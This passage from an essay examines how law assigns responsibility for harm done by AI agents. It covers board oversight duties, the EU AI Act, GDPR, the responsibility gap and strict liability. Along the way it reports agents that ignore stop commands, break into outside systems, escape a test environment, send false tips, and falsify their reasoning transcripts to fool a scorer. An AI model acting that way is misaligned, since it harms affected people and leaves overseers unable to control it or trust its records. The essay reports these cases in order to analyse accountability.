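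Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they have to show bad faith. The test is "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight", which a later opinion on the Delaware Courts website repeats. The plaintiff in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) got further than most. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria, in an outbreak linked to three deaths. *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (Frawley, Frumkin and Veeraraghavan, 2019) reports that tests had allegedly found listeria in company plants from 2013 onwards. Managers saw the results, but according to Skadden (2019), the board's minutes showed no discussion of them.

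The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed, without deciding whether the directors were liable. Food safety was "mission critical" for an ice-cream maker, and the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring it. Blue Bell's nominal compliance with federal food rules did not show that the board had one, because those rules did not ensure that reports reached the board.

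A company like PocketOS, which keeps other firms' reservations, might face a similar argument if an agent destroyed those records and the board had never asked who could delete the database. Its directors would not need to know how an agent works to ask that. But the duty requires only a good-faith effort, so a board can meet it with a reporting system that misses most of what agents do wrong.

### What European law expects of an overseer

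The EU's AI Act is more specific about what the overseer herself should understand. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
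- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produced;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These five abilities resemble the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, except that Article 14 has no requirement about the overseer's intentions. An overseer could have all five abilities and still be reluctant to stop the agent because she has promised her director a finished program by Friday.

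The stop button is of little use against an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds. Learning how an agent will behave is harder than it looks, because it can pass three versions of a task and fail the fourth. A provider can describe the kinds of failure it has seen in testing, but the overseer still has to find out how the agent handles her own firm's work. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach ill-suited to systems that people buy to work largely without supervision. They add that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the company that trains the model, the company that builds an agent on it and the firm that uses the agent.

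The high-risk duties are not yet in force. In June 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them until December 2, 2027, for systems used in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring and education, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not cover the billing program because, like most office agents, it falls outside the high-risk categories.

Data protection law would already apply if the wholesale firm had an agent decide which sole traders may buy on credit. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under official guidelines from 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human check is only a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider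 all the relevant data.

Courts have considered how much people actually contribute to automated decisions, whatever their job titles. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over automated decisions to dismiss drivers for suspected fraud, finding that human involvement was little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

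In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 writes the test into law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers may specify which cases count. The Act also lets firms automate more decisions than before if they tell the people affected, let them contest the result and offer them human intervention. In its guidance on AI, the UK regulator expects reviewers to weigh a system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely.

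A firm benefits from claiming that a person was involved in a decision, because the restrictions on automated decisions then no longer apply. The claim is easy to test with simple arithmetic. If an agent processes 600 credit applications a day and one employee approves them all in seven hours, she has 42 seconds for each, which is barely enough time to open the file.

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that the company must intelligibly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a formula is not enough. This standard is hard to meet with an agent, because the agent's own account may leave out what mattered. The head of billing could instead decide the application herself and give her own reasons, but the agent would then save her much less work.

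| Rule | What somebody has to understand | Can a person do this with current agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Centro | The document she approves (domain understanding) | Yes for a list of customers, no for code she can't read |
| Delaware's reliance rule | That her source is competent and carefully chosen (behavioural understanding) | Yes, after enough testing, but an agent may not count as a source |
| Caremark and Marchand | Which risks matter most, and what reports about them mean (domain understanding) | Yes |
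| Article 14 | The system's abilities, limits and output (behavioural and domain understanding) | Partly, because agents fail unevenly |
| Meaningful human involvement | The individual case (domain understanding) | Yes, if she has time for each case |
| Information about the logic involved | How the system reached its decision (understanding of reasons) | Doubtful for most agents |

*What Counsel Cannot Verify* (2026), from the barristers' chambers No5, argues that a fake citation is easy to catch because anyone can look it up. But an AI-written argument can cite only real judgments and still misread them or ignore the best point on the other side. Checking the finished text does not show whether the system was justified in taking each step. No5 is right, but a barrister in court has to justify the argument, not how the system produced it, and she can do that by reading the judgments. The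 warning matters more for a client or manager who could not follow the judgments.

### The responsibility gap

None of these rules settles the problem of moral responsibility that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. The operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition if the manufacturer has told her what to expect. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is to blame. But a machine that learns may do harm that neither of them could have predicted, and then nobody meets the condition. Matthias concluded that society has to either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of what they do.

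Someone still chose to use the agent. A person who lets an unfamiliar dog loose in a playground cannot excuse herself by saying she didn't know what it would do, because her not knowing was the reason to keep it on a lead. Nor can a firm use that excuse if it gives an untested agent the power to delete the firm's records. This argument applies whenever a reasonable person would have seen that something might go wrong, even if she couldn't have said what.

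The gap is therefore smaller for today's agents than Matthias's argument suggests. There is no gap for the credit notes, since the head of billing could have found the fault with what she already knew. Nor is there one if the database connection exposes customers' details, since the firm could have asked a security engineer beforehand. A gap remains when the firm tested the agent, limited its access and checked samples, but the agent still did harm in a way nobody had reason to expect. Such accidents have always happened, but a firm that runs thousands of agent tasks a day will have more of them.

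### Control without watching

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions under which people still control a machine that acts without them. The debate they joined was mostly about weapons.

*Tracking* requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. If the head of billing's reason for sending reminders is to collect money that customers owe, a program that tracks that reason will stop sending reminders to a customer once he owes nothing.

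*Tracing* requires that what the machine did can be traced to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine or approve its steps, and a person who presses a button every few seconds may still fail to meet either one.

An incident in early 2026 shows how some of the conditions can be met without the others. Fortune (2026) reports that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk and ignore her repeated commands to stop. By Yue's account, she had told the agent to check with her before acting. It had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its working notes, and it lost her instruction in the process.

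Tracking failed because the agent stopped responding to Yue's reason for wanting the emails left alone. But tracing succeeded about as well as it ever will, because she understood agents better than almost any other user, chose to connect this one to her inbox, and afterwards called it a rookie mistake. So someone could answer for the agent even though it was out of control.

The billing program meets the tracing condition less well than the other one. The head of billing accepts responsibility for the reminders and understands what they do to customers, but she doesn't understand what the agent can do with a database. Someone at the developer may, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept a designer as the person who understands the system. But the designer has never heard of her firm, so each of them understands only part of what went wrong. The account also leaves open how much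 understanding is enough, which is what a manager most needs to know.

### People who absorb the blame

When nobody is clearly responsible for a failure, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can absorb the blame for a failure in a similar way, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if she had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public attention focused more on the operators or pilots than on the systems that had confused them.

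In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that almost never required intervention, which people do badly.

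Approval prompts can produce the same result in an office. The agent's log will show when the head of billing approved the connection to the customer database, but not that she had no way to judge it. A firm that wants to blame the right person should record what each approver clicked, what she could see, and what she was competent to decide.

### When nobody can read the evidence

All these ways of assigning responsibility depend on someone finding out afterwards what happened. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise their systems in exchange for new capabilities. It opens with incidents from 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a police department a false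 tip, and Google's Gemini hacked several companies after escaping from a test environment.

The argument matters most where the law distinguishes between a mistake and a deliberate act. An employee who bills a customer for money the customer does not owe has made a mistake if she forgot the credit note, but may have committed fraud if she remembered it. Similarly, the billing agent may have overlooked returned goods, or it may have learned that it can improve its collection figures because some people pay any demand that looks official. The first batch of letters would be identical in both cases, so what the agent wrote while it worked might be the only quick way to tell the difference. That evidence is weakening as models do more reasoning without writing it down.

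Together with two other lawyers, O'Keefe and Winter had already argued that developers should design agents to obey the law. Their paper, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), warns that capable agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. But when the legality of an action depends on its purpose, it is hard to confirm that an agent has obeyed the law without some evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

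The Hugging Face break-in shows how weak that evidence can be. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own written reasoning and a message board. The agents had researched how to falsify or delete those transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better ones.

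Henry concludes, more narrowly than Winter, that people lacked evidence in this case partly because they had not collected it. OpenAI claims in its report that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running at the time. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's internal activity either, partly because the tools for doing so are still immature.

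Repeating a task under different conditions can also provide evidence of an agent's purpose. The head of billing's firm could run the agent again on the same ledger, once with a target for collections and once without. If it chases people who owe nothing only when it has a target, the firm has learned something about its aims without relying on its written reasoning. This works only while the model is still available. METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not either. A rule requiring developers to preserve any model involved in a serious incident would help, even if models stopped writing down their reasoning.

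### Making somebody pay anyway

Strict liability, an old legal rule, avoids all these difficulties. Under it, whoever carries on a dangerous activity pays for the harm it does, however careful they were. If a tiger bites a visitor, for example, its owner must compensate the visitor, and the court doesn't have to establish what the owner knew or why the tiger attacked. If the same rule covered AI agents, a firm would have to compensate customers harmed by its agent even if nobody understood why the agent acted as it did.

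The rule would also give firms a reason to prevent harm. Suppose customers had to bear the full $20,000 cost of a serious billing error. The firm would then gain nothing from the head of billing's check, which averts $320 of harm per program. If the firm had to compensate customers, it would pay for her check and any other that averted more harm than it cost. It could choose between checks by their results, without understanding why the agent fails.

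European law is moving a little way in this direction. From December 9, 2026, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost personal data caused by defective software without proving that its maker was careless. They still have to show a defect, and the directive does not cover a business customer's lost time. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for going further and making AI developers strictly liable for harms from the risks specific to advanced AI.

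Strict liability works less well when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. If a firm with $2 million runs an agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $50 million of damage, the expected harm is $5,000 per run, but the firm can expect to pay only $200. Compulsory insurance would close much of that gap. To set the premium, the insurer would want to know how likely the agent is to fail. A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters, so somebody would have to understand the agent well enough to estimate the risk.

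A victim also has to find out who harmed him. A customer who gets a wrongful bill knows who sent it, but someone whose bank details leaked may never trace the leak to a particular wholesaler's agent. Under strict liability, he doesn't have to prove that the firm was careless, but he still has to prove that its agent caused the harm. For that he needs logs that the firm kept and an expert who can read them.

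Compensation also cannot replace punishment, because a company that can afford it could treat it as a running cost. But Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that American law convicts a company through the guilty mind of an employee, and English law through that of a senior manager. If an agent does what would otherwise be fraud but no person intended it, there may be nobody to convict.

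Finally, a cheque would settle the claim of the customer who returned his goods, but he might reasonably ask what happened and whether it will happen again next month. The head of billing can tell him that the reminder went out because the program ignored credit notes, and that she has since compared the list with her ledger. If the agent had exposed his bank details instead, she could tell him only that it had asked her permission to connect to the database and that she had clicked "approve".
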